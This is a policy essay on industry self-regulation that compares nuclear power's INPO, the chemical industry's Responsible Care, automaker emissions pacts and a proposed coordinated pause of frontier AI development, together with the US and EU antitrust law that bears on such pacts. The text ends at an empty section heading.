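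INPO then gives each operator a confidential report with recommendations. In a closed session once a year, it also shows the chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst (Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*). An executive near the bottom has to face colleagues whose companies would suffer from an accident at his plant. Responsible Care also relied on embarrassment, but its members graded themselves, so a poor performer could give itself a good report.

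The third part of the system is insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that the utilities own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers only INPO members. A utility that left INPO would lose this insurance, and one that did badly in INPO's inspections could pay more for it. Ordinary insurance had not been enough to make the operators build an effective self-regulatory body. They did so only after the Three Mile Island accident, although they already had liability cover and a federal law had, since 1975, made them share the excess cost of a major accident anywhere in the country.

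INPO has no legal authority over the utilities, but when persuasion fails, the public regulator can act. The NRC, which Rees calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", can take away a plant's licence. Utilities therefore have more reason to follow INPO's confidential advice, because INPO can disclose it to the NRC. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Trout, drawing on Rees, describes how INPO forced out the chief executive and chief operating officer of one plant owner by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

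### How well it has worked

According to the NRC, every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO since the organization began. Camacho writes that the country has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. He also cites a 1998 MIT study whose model linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

Universal membership makes INPO's effect hard to isolate. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that when almost every company in an industry joins a programme at the same time, researchers have no non-members to compare them with. Federal regulation of nuclear plants also tightened after the accident. The evidence that INPO succeeded is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed, even though most people who have studied INPO think well of it.

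INPO also had an easier task in one respect, because its advice saves its members money. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that restarting a plant after even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A chemical company that installs equipment to capture its emissions may never get the money back.

### The price of secrecy

Secrecy probably makes operators more willing to discuss their mistakes, but it also prevents people who live near a plant from seeing how INPO ranks it, so they have to trust the NRC to act on what INPO knows. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) examined whether the NRC was using INPO's reports in place of its own oversight. The question has become more pressing. Camacho reports that the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and that Nieh has defended this by citing the strength of the industry's safety culture. Much of the evidence for that strength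 is in reports that the public cannot read.

Shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging information about both began to come out. Trout recounts that other nuclear companies pressed the two sides to settle, which they abruptly did. The utilities wanted to prevent bad publicity as well as accidents. King and Lenox similarly note that a chemical trade association can protect its members by improving the public's perception of pollution without reducing pollution itself. Confidential self-regulation therefore needs a regulator that can see everything the industry body sees and still carries out its own inspections.

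### Six conditions and frontier AI

The nuclear programme, INPO, had several advantages that the chemical programme lacked. Because it had them all at once, comparing the two cases cannot establish which mattered most.

| Condition | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Yes | Yes | Plausible, but untested by a major disaster |
| Few members | No, 130 to 160 | Yes, about 26 | Yes, at the frontier itself |
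| Universal membership | No, about 9% of companies | Yes | No |
| Outside inspection | No | Yes | Limited and mostly voluntary |
| Sanctions | None used | Peer pressure, insurance, referral to the regulator | Almost none between companies |
| Public agency able to act | Yes, but with no role in the programme | Yes | Partly |

Trout thinks AI developers share a reputation much as the utilities do, and that one careless company could bring a public backlash on the rest. A shared reputation would give developers a reason to police each other, and would also tempt each of them to save money on safety, since the others would bear most of the damage from a disaster. But the comparison holds only if the public blames the whole industry. A developer that markets itself as the careful one might expect to gain customers from a rival's accident, which no utility could hope for after Three Mile Island.

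The small number of frontier developers should make self-regulation easier, because a few companies can watch each other more easily than 160 can. Incomplete membership is the harder problem, since neither the Frontier Model Forum nor the Seoul commitments cover every major developer. A utility that refused to join INPO would still need an American licence and American insurance, whereas a foreign AI developer may need neither to reach users in the United States, particularly if it publishes its model's weights.

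AI developers already undergo some inspection. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that developers have partnered with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. These evaluations cover less than an INPO visit, in which inspectors assess both the plant and how the company runs it. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four approaches to governing AI systems in use and rates industry self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest. Three of the measures it considers cannot work under that approach because they need a trusted outsider to vouch for what a company reports. The ratings are matters of judgement, and the paper acknowledges that an industry consortium with accredited laboratories or independent auditors could do better.

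King and Lenox could detect the failure of Responsible Care only because the government made factories report their emissions every year in a standard form. They warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers publish test results, but they choose many of the tests themselves. A self-regulation programme for AI could therefore fail in the same way for years without outside researchers being able to show it.

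The Frontier Model Forum's weakest point is its lack of sanctions, and Trout writes that the Forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. He proposes that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer they jointly own, so that each would have money at stake in the others' safety. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund his research. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a related argument based on car insurance, where insurers pay for an institute that rates vehicle safety and lose money if its ratings are wrong. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers have been withdrawing from AI risks, so developers could not easily copy this arrangement at present.

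The last condition is a public agency with the power to act. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) writes that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". That is considerable power, but it would not support an industry code in the way the NRC supports INPO. A company needs to know that breaking the code makes the government more likely to stop its model. If officials act on criteria that outsiders cannot see, following the code may make no difference.

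King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the verdict. These could be an active regulator, an independent certifier, or possibly journalists and campaign groups. FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory organisation, likewise works under a public agency. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), however, argue from aviation and nuclear power in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that private bodies can use the companies' own expertise and resources. This is a substantial advantage where a government agency knows less about a technology than the people who build it.

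### Regional utilities and direct competitors

One objection to the comparison with electric utilities is that AI companies compete directly for the same customers. Most of the utilities that founded INPO served separate regions, and King and Lenox agree that government regulation reduced competition among them. A utility could therefore show another utility's engineers around its control room without losing customers.

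The oil industry raised the same objection after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, when the president's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill suggested it consider a body modelled on INPO. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* warned that collective action by oil executives would raise antitrust concerns that trouble regulated utilities less, and that companies would worry about exposing their secrets. The commission opened its chapter on the industry with the motto "Safety is not proprietary." World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* noted that oil had many more companies and much more varied technology than nuclear power.

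The motto is partly right for AI. Developers can share accounts of accidents and methods of protecting model weights without giving away much that a rival could sell. Independent inspectors could also see secrets that competitors should not. But INPO has never had to ask a utility to generate less electricity over the long run, and by preventing shutdowns it has helped its members generate more. Under a pacing agreement, a developer would have to delay the product it sells. The nuclear example is therefore a poor precedent for slowing down together, though it is a good one for common safeguards.

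Dozens of companies, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor, and this competition is now testing INPO. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join as early as this year, and INPO was in talks with many others. Most of the newcomers have yet to build a reactor, so staying out of the scheme is not the same as an operator refusing to be inspected. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said the company needed to better understand how the NRC would oversee very small reactors before committing fully to INPO's framework.

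## The coordinated pausing scheme and American antitrust law

A coordinated pause would restrict output, which neither Responsible Care nor INPO did, and agreements to produce less are especially suspect under American antitrust law. The most detailed design is in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Alaga and Schuett, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Unlike the open letter of the same year, their scheme would let work continue until a test finds a dangerous capability in a developer's model.

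### The five steps

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops building and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop the same kinds of work on their own similar models.
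4. The first developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use. The others take similar precautions where they need to.
5. Work resumes once a safety threshold has been met, which may be more demanding than the test that set off the pause.

Alaga and Schuett leave two important definitions open. The first is what counts as failing a test. They want a pause to be rare because it is so intrusive, but a test that is too hard to fail would let a dangerous model through. The second is what makes two models "similar", which could depend on design, size, training data or computing power. A broad definition would catch more models with the same hidden capability, but it would also take more competing products off the market.

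"Coordinated Pausing" acknowledges that it has no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits. It predicts that a pause would give researchers time to study a real dangerous model instead of a toy one. Companies would also have a reason to share safety methods, since one company's failure would make them all pause. But a leading company could provoke a pause to delay its competitors. Companies could also keep improving their algorithms on small models during the pause, then apply full computing power when it ended, producing a sudden jump in capability.

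### One failed test, four versions

Suppose company A is training a model called Heron, and companies B and C are training similar models. Halfway through training, a test shows that Heron can break into a power company's network without human help. What happens next depends on which of the scheme's four versions is in force.

In the first version, pausing is voluntary. Company A has promised nothing, and it may have designed the test itself. If it publishes the result, researchers and journalists can press all three companies to stop, but each company decides whether to pause and for how long. If Company C carries on, the same capability may appear in its model. Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other versions, though this one is the easiest to start and the quickest to adapt.

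In the second version, the companies have signed a pausing agreement. An outside evaluator runs the test, A must notify B and C, and all three must stop until they collectively decide the safety threshold has been met. They monitor each other, an arbitrator settles disputes, and a company that breaks the contract pays a penalty. But if the pause costs B $40 million a week and the penalty is $200 million, B gains by breaking the contract once it expects the pause to last more than five weeks. Alaga and Schuett therefore suggest large penalties tied to revenue. As a variation, the Frontier Model Forum could make pausing a condition of membership.

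In the third version, each company signs a separate contract with a mutual auditor. The auditor tests Heron, tells A to stop, notifies B and C, and later decides when each may resume. The companies never need to discuss the pause with each other. The auditor runs the same tests on every model, and A has less opportunity to skew them. Alaga and Schuett think this version comes close to the best balance between what is desirable and what is feasible, though they doubt that companies will readily give one auditor so much power. If each company hired its own auditor instead, a company that was behind might welcome a failed test as a chance to catch up.

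In the fourth version, a statute requires A to hire an auditor and report the failure to a regulator. The regulator alerts B and C, supervises the investigation, fines companies that disobey, and decides when work can resume. Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require this, because only this version gives a democratically accountable body a say in the decision. They warn that legislation takes time, that developers may lobby for weak rules, and that a regulator may be reluctant to enforce them.

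### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court has long read this as covering only unreasonable restraints. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring cases.

A plaintiff must first show an agreement. Business Law Today's *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025* gives the Supreme Court's definition, a conscious commitment to a common scheme, and adds that a court may infer one from a wink or a handshake. Similar behaviour alone does not prove an agreement. If B reads about Heron's failure, worries about its own model and stops work, it has not agreed to anything. But if B first asks A whether it will stop too, and A says yes, the two probably have an agreement.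 Public statements are harder to classify. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) describes a class action alleging that four companies reached an agreement largely through public statements.

The court then decides whether the agreement was unreasonable, using one of two main tests. Under the per se rule, it condemns some kinds of agreement among competitors without considering their justification, because they have almost always proved harmful. Price fixing, dividing up markets and restricting output usually fall under this rule. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The defendants can then show that it also helped competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. If the defendants' justification survives, the court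 weighs the harms against the benefits.

The choice of test often decides the case. It also affects what a company risks by joining a pause, since private plaintiffs can recover three times their loss. If a court found that a six-month pause had cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each, the loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million. Plaintiffs could collect the full award from any one of the companies.

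### Three Supreme Court cases

In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), major oil companies had bought surplus gasoline from small refiners to stop it from pushing prices down. They argued that they were ending ruinous competition. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because price fixing is illegal per se. The companies also said that federal officials had known about the buying programme and approved of it. The Court held that tacit approval from officials gave no immunity, because Congress had set up a formal approval procedure and the companies had not used it. Informal encouragement from the White House would therefore give a coordinated pause little legal protection. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, places output restrictions in the same per se category as price fixing.

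*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the most awkward precedent for a safety pact. The society's code of ethics stopped members from bidding against each other on price, which the society argued would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) quotes the Court's holding that the rule of reason does not allow a defence based on the assumption that "competition itself is unreasonable". An agreement to pause could therefore escape the per se rule and still be unlawful if the companies' only justification was that racing is dangerous.

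Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient about AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on third parties. The second reason doesn't distinguish the cases very well, since an unsafe bridge also endangers people who did not hire the engineer. The companies would have to rely mainly on the scale of the danger and produce evidence of it, which the engineers never had to do.

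*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) concerned private lawyers in Washington who represented poor defendants for low fees paid by the city. In 1983 about a hundred of them agreed to take no new cases until the city paid more, and it soon raised the fees. The lawyers argued that better pay would improve their clients' defence. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal per se because competitors had withheld their services to raise their price. Developers who paused for safety would not be seeking a higher price, which is a real difference. But the case shows that a good cause carries little weight once a court has classified an agreement as a bare restraint on price and output.

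### Felstead's dilemma

In 2025, Felstead estimated the antitrust risk of each of the four versions of the pausing scheme. His analysis gives the following results for Heron.

| Version | Why company B stops | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with A and C | High, probably under the per se rule |
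| Mutual auditor | A contract with the auditor | Uncertain, with an arguable case for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | A statute | None from obeying it |

The antitrust risk is highest where the companies bind each other most directly. In his June 2026 article, Felstead argues that this risk is hard to avoid. A pause needs commitment, notice to the other companies, verification and consequences for cheating, and each of these is also evidence of an agreement and its terms. If the companies drop the contract, monitoring and penalties to reduce their legal risk, each again has reason to doubt that the others have stopped.

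Alaga and Schuett hoped to avoid the problem by having each company deal separately with an auditor or the Frontier Model Forum, though they stressed that they were not antitrust experts. The Forum is a doubtful solution, because the engineers' society was also an association that enforced a rule on its members. The auditor is better, but Felstead points out that one company's failure would still stop another's product. Courts can also infer an agreement from companies' parallel dealings with a go-between. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent identical demands to eight film distributors in a letter that named them all. The Supreme Court inferred that the distributors had agreed with each other, partly because each complied knowing that the others had received the same demands.

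Felstead's dilemma settles only the first of the two legal questions, whether the firms have made an agreement. Lawful joint ventures are also agreements, with written commitments, monitoring and penalties. The legality of a pausing agreement would therefore depend on whether the court found it reasonable, and that would depend heavily on which test the court applied.

### The case for the rule of reason

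One argument against applying the per se rule to a pausing agreement comes from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football. The Supreme Court declined to apply the rule because sports teams cannot offer a competition unless they agree on some rules. Felstead thinks a mutual auditor using objective tests, with no discretion over the result, could support a similar argument. But AI companies already sell their models without a pausing agreement, so they would have to persuade a court that their product is a safe model and that no company could supply one while the others raced. The NCAA still lost under the rule of reason, so avoiding the per se rule would not by itself make the agreement legal.

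O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, relies instead on some Supreme Court opinions in which the Court gave professional standards a fuller hearing than it would give the same rules in an ordinary industry. According to O'Keefe, the standard would have to come from a professional body, avoid directly affecting price or output, and correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge the quality of the work. A code of ethics that forbade AI engineers to build unsafe systems might qualify. He claims only that the argument is respectable and does not predict that such a code would survive the rule of reason. The argument also supports a pause less than it supports a safety standard, because stopping work on Heron and its competitors directly reduces output.

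A third argument relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which protects a restriction that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks this doctrine covers agreements that prevent a catastrophe, because preventing one increases output in the long run. This argument treats safety as a benefit that antitrust law already recognises, so it avoids the engineers' mistake of attacking competition itself. The companies would still have to show that the catastrophe was likely enough and that the pause would make it less likely.

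Much may depend on how the companies describe their agreement. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that the companies had trapped themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have described a joint effort to write safety protocols, with later releases as a side effect. Holland & Knight likewise contrasts an agreement to slow development collectively with one to invest together in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. But these are different agreements. If A, B and C really set their own timetables, B can release its model the day after Heron fails, but if they have privately agreed that B will wait, the research project only disguises a pause.

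Less restrictive cooperation is easier to defend under antitrust law. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, told the federal agencies that coordination on standards and safety testing should ordinarily be judged under the rule of reason. A federal statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, already guarantees this for many joint research projects. But Felstead finds that the Act does not cover restrictions on output, so a joint test of Heron could qualify while the pause that followed probably would not. Even closed safety projects carry some antitrust risk. An article in ProMarket argues that Project Glasswing, in which about 40 large firms share security information and get access to an advanced model, could shut out rivals who need the same protection.

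The specialists who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November 2026 disagreed over how much the existing rules can handle. Some thought the rule of reason could deal with genuine safety cooperation, perhaps with guidance from the agencies. One objected that courts would have to weigh safety against lost competition, which the engineers' case arguably forbids, and might then have to do the same for many other social goals. Another noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

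Uncertainty about antitrust law can discourage AI firms from cooperating, even if most cooperation is legal. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already publicly released. He suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. The companies also had trade secrets to protect, so antitrust law may be only part of the explanation.

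### Lawful cooperation in Europe

Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, are more optimistic, but they write about European Union competition law, which applies to American companies that do business in the EU and allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. They examine fourteen forms of cooperation, including shared standards, information exchange and mutual monitoring, and conclude that carefully structured versions should not raise serious legal concerns. Their article appeared two years before the pausing scheme. The most similar arrangement it discusses is OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that is close to building human-level AI.

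Article 101(1) of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and treats limits on output as restrictions by their nature. To obtain an exemption under Article 101(3), the companies must prove that the agreement improves production or technical progress, that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, that every restriction is indispensable, and that the agreement does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

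Hua and Belfield treat safety improvements as a benefit that can outweigh higher prices or lower output. That view favors a safety pact more than the engineers' case does. Heron's developers might also satisfy the third condition, since each could show that the danger would remain if it stopped alone. The last condition is harder to meet, because a pause works best when every frontier developer joins, which leaves little competition in the affected work. A short pause limited to one dangerous capability would have a better chance than a general slowdown. An agreement that begins as a technical collaboration can still break European law. The European Commission fined several car makers over one involving emissions technology.

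### Asking the government for a rule

American law gives competitors much more freedom to seek a rule from the government than to agree on one themselves. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had jointly run a partly deceptive publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid companies to seek legislation together, even if their aim is to hurt competitors. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended this protection to lobbying executive officials. The resulting Noerr-Pennington doctrine reflects the constitutional right to petition the government. Under the doctrine, a restriction that the government imposes also counts as the government's own act.

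Companies A, B and C can therefore jointly draft and lobby for a bill that would require them all to stop when a model like Heron fails a test, but they may not privately impose the same rule on one another. If Congress passes the bill, each company stops because the law requires it to, and Felstead notes that obeying a binding legal mandate is plainly not a conspiracy.

Companies lose the protection for petitioning if their petition is a sham, such as a series of baseless objections filed only to delay a rival. The trial lawyers could lawfully have lobbied the city for higher fees, but the Supreme Court refused to protect their boycott because they used it to get the city to act. Developers likewise cannot claim the protection for an agreement to withhold their models until Congress passes a safety law.

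The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which protects efforts to influence government from antitrust liability, does not necessarily cover a private standard that companies hope governments will adopt. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a private fire-safety association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of its model electrical code, which many states and cities routinely adopted as law. The Supreme Court still denied immunity, because the steel makers had manipulated a private body and had an economic interest in the result. A coalition of leading AI developers could also be denied immunity if it wrote a private testing standard that kept smaller rivals out.

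The wording of a pausing statute would also matter. Alaga and Schuett describe a regulator that alerts other developers and asks them to suspend similar work. B and C could refuse such a request, and if they agreed with each other to comply, that agreement would again be a private pact. An order that binds each company separately would avoid this.

Antitrust law strongly favours public regulation over private agreement for a binding pause among American competitors. A statute can openly include the commitment, notice, verification and penalties that would incriminate the companies if they put them in a contract. Even an antitrust exemption for a private pause would require government action. The advantage of public regulation is much smaller for other kinds of restraint. Any company can already pause alone, admit outside evaluators or publish its test results without a new law, and competitors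 can probably develop safety tests together if they don't discuss prices or release plans.

The doctrine protects companies whether or not the rule they ask for is a good one. It protected the railroads' campaign against the truckers, and it would equally protect developers who lobbied for testing requirements that only the largest companies could afford. It also does not make Congress act, and Felstead saw no sign in June 2026 that a pausing statute was imminent. But a developer cannot use antitrust law as an excuse for failing to seek mutual restraint, because even if its lawyers advise against signing a pact with its rivals, it can still join those rivals in asking for a law with the same terms.

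## Car makers' agreements on emissions

In 1969, the U.S. Justice Department accused American car makers of using a joint research programme to keep pollution controls off their cars. In 2019, four companies agreed with California to cut emissions faster than the federal government planned to require, and the Justice Department investigated them too. In 2021, the European Commission fined German car makers that had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

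The American and German companies were accused of setting a ceiling on pollution control that no member would exceed, whereas the California agreement set a floor that every member had to reach. Suppose three car makers would remove 20, 50 and 80 per cent of a pollutant on their own. A floor of 50 raises the average from 50 to 60, because the dirtiest company has to improve. A ceiling of 50 lowers the average to 40, because the cleanest company cuts back. If all three agree to remove exactly 50 per cent, the average stays the same, but no company is left to show regulators that 80 is possible.

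### The American smog case

By the mid-1950s, scientists had traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to cars. In 1955 the members of the Automobile Manufacturers Association, who built 99 per cent of the cars, trucks and buses produced in the United States, signed a cross-licensing agreement. It let each company use the others' patents on pollution controls without paying royalties. The companies also agreed to exchange technical data and to share the cost of patents they bought from outsiders. A Chrysler vice president said that companies could solve a problem of public interest faster by sharing knowledge and work than by competing.

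The Justice Department came to believe that the programme had the opposite effect. Its staff set out the evidence in a memorandum that a congressman later had printed in the Congressional Record (1971). According to the memorandum, the companies had three understandings besides sharing patents: no company would seek a publicity advantage from a solution to smog, the industry would announce each device on a single date, and no company would install a device before an agreed date.

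The best example involves a cheap valve. About a quarter of a car's pollution escaped from the crankcase, the housing around the crankshaft. In 1959 General Motors discovered that a valve already used on military vehicles could stop this. The cross-licensing agreement did not yet cover crankcase devices, so General Motors could have installed the valve alone and gained an advantage. Instead, the companies extended the agreement to cover them and put the valve only on 1961 models sold in California. They called this a voluntary contribution, but it was plainly an attempt to forestall regulation. An American Motors document noted that an early announcement might slow down the state's regulators and deter the governor from calling a special session of the legislature.

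Two of the smaller companies were willing to put the valve on all their 1962 cars, but no company did. The valve became standard nationwide on 1963 models and cost the buyer $5 to $10, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*. The delay spared each company the cost of a part that did not help to sell cars. It also protected the industry, because one company's early success with the valve would have made it harder for the others to tell regulators that they could not do the same.

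Companies noticed breaches easily, because a company with a cleaner car wants customers to know. When Ford publicised an exhaust device in 1957, the other car makers complained that it had more or less broken a promise, and Ford toned down its publicity. Advertising is public, but AI developers can hide their progress, so all else equal, a pact against advertising safety is easier to sustain than a pact against racing.

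The agreement failed when outsiders entered the market. California law required exhaust controls on new cars about a year after the state approved two devices. In July 1963 the industry told state officials that a solution was probably seven to ten years away. In June 1964 the state approved four devices made by companies outside the car industry, and in August the car makers promised to meet the deadline for 1966 models, as The Pop History Dig's *Smog Conspiracy* recounts. They used their own systems instead of the approved devices.

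The memorandum is a prosecutor's account that no court tested at trial. The companies denied wrongdoing, and a grand jury sat for eighteen months without returning an indictment. The staff also found no evidence that the companies had tried to interfere with the outside device makers. But much of the memorandum consists of the companies' own minutes and letters, and an association official testified that no company had adopted a device on its own. The evidence for a common timetable is therefore strong, though it is weaker on how much sooner cleaner cars would have arrived without one.

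The case ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. The companies refused to admit liability because an admission would have helped others sue them for triple damages, as the federal district court in Los Angeles explained in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), a revised version of the decree, separates useful from harmful cooperation. It allowed the companies to research and develop devices together and file joint statements with regulators, but barred them from agreeing to delay installation, to restrict each other's choice of date, or to withhold their individual statements from regulators. If they agreed to restrict publicity about their research, they had to send the Justice Department a copy of the agreement.

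More than twenty states and several cities then sued, and many asked the court to make the companies install pollution controls on cars already sold. Real (1973), the judge in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, dismissed these claims. He thought the cross-licensing agreement was lawful in itself, though the companies had also agreed to withhold data and devices unless all of them consented. He held that antitrust law could not provide the remedy even if the companies had conspired to delay, because it exists to protect competition and the states were really asking him to abate a nuisance. Antitrust law could therefore stop companies from agreeing to limit pollution controls, but it could not set a minimum standard for them. Congress had already begun to set such standards with the emissions deadlines in the Clean Air Act of 1970.

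S. Smith Griswold, the chief air pollution officer for Los Angeles County, suspected the ceiling in June 1964 as an outsider, without seeing any internal documents. He said that ten years of cooperation had produced little except a guarantee that no manufacturer would "break ranks". The companies adopted devices on the same dates, the association made nearly all their announcements, and they kept saying exhaust controls were years away until someone else offered some.

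### The German diesel case

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and contribute to smog. Car makers can remove most of them by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust, where it helps turn the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Using more AdBlue removes more of the nitrogen oxides but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. A company could therefore compete by offering a cleaner car, a longer interval between refills, or both.

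Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, discussed this technology at regular technical meetings. Between June 2009 and October 2014, they agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and how far a car should go between refills. They also assured each other that none would clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Each company saved space and money, and none had to worry that a rival would advertise a cleaner diesel. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the companies had the technology to do better than the law required and that their agreement kept buyers from getting less polluting cars (DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021)).

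The Commission objected because the companies had removed their uncertainty about whether a rival would do more than the law required. It did not need to show that the agreement allowed any car to exceed the legal limit. Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021) notes that the Commission had never before fined companies solely for colluding to restrict a technical development. For that reason, the Commission reduced every fine by 20 per cent, and by another 10 per cent because the companies had admitted their part and settled.

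The fines totaled €875 million, with Volkswagen fined €502 million and BMW about €373 million (La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*). Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel (Competition Intelligence's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning* (2021)). Such immunity gives each member of a secret pact a reason to report it before another member does. This makes an illegal ceiling less stable, but it would also make a well-meant private pause less stable if the law did not allow the pause.

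The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were lawful: standardising the filler neck for AdBlue, discussing quality standards for the fluid, and jointly developing a software platform for controlling the dose. These arrangements made the technology cheaper or easier to use without settling how well any company's cars would clean their exhaust. The law firm Ashurst's commentary, *The car emission cleaning cartel*, concludes that competitors may cooperate on sustainability when this helps competition, but may not use it as cover for a cartel.

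Outsiders had less evidence here than in Los Angeles. A car that only just meets the legal limit looks the same whether its maker agreed with its rivals or wanted to save money. The tank sizes were visible, but several companies could have chosen similar sizes for innocent engineering reasons. The useful evidence was in what the companies discussed at their meetings, which regulators could have asked to see.

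### The California agreement

In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced a framework with California's air regulator to cut the greenhouse gas emissions of their new cars nationwide by about 3.7 per cent a year from model years 2022 to 2026. The Trump administration had proposed freezing the federal standard at its 2020 level. The framework was less demanding than the Obama-era rules that the administration wanted to replace, so it was also a compromise in the companies' favour.

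The companies gained a predictable standard that they could meet with the same cars in every state. California got cleaner cars and the companies' promise not to challenge its power to set its own rules. Buyers could expect to spend less on fuel, though some might pay more for the car.

In August 2019 the Justice Department's antitrust division asked the companies about the deal. It was concerned that competitors had agreed among themselves on what kind of cars to sell, which could raise prices or reduce choice. Makan Delrahim, who led the division, publicly defended the inquiry, arguing that a popular goal does not excuse collusion. He was right about the law, as the engineers' case in the previous section showed. But the companies' main commitments were to a public regulator, and it was unclear whether they had promised each other anything.

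The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action. That June, John Elias, a lawyer in the division, told Congress that the division's leaders had ordered the investigation the day after President Trump attacked the deal on Twitter. If his account is right, the inquiry is poor evidence that such agreements are legally dangerous in themselves, but it shows that officials who dislike a safety pact can use antitrust law to burden the companies that join it, whatever the result. Because the department never published a ruling, the case gives other companies little guidance.

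The four companies and Volvo signed separate binding contracts with California in August 2020. An outsider could read the terms and see that each company was free to build cleaner cars than its contract required. The outsider could therefore have distinguished this agreement from the German one without knowing anyone's motives.

### Signs of a floor and signs of a ceiling

Companies that trust each other, exchange technical data and notice breaches can cooperate either to raise safety or to hold it down. An outsider can therefore learn little from an arrangement being called a safety pact, and has to look at what it still allows members to do alone.

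| Feature | Sign of a floor | Sign of a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Members must do at least a stated amount | Members promise not to exceed a common level |
| Results | Some members do better than the minimum | All stay at the minimum, though some could do better |
| Timing | Each company adopts a safeguard when it is ready | All wait for a common date |
| Publicity | Companies may publish and advertise their own safety work | The group controls announcements |
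| Regulators | Members may give separate and conflicting advice | Members agree to speak only through the group |
| Feasibility | Members show regulators what their best safeguards can do | Members call a safeguard impossible until an outsider supplies it |

No single sign is conclusive, but the signs are more persuasive together, particularly when the companies keep the terms secret. Companies may prefer a common date because they need time to test a device, and the official who testified about the smog agreement said that the agreement sometimes pressed slower companies to move before they were ready. A uniform standard can also begin as a minimum and become a maximum if regulators treat it as the most that anyone can achieve.

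### Where the comparison with AI fails

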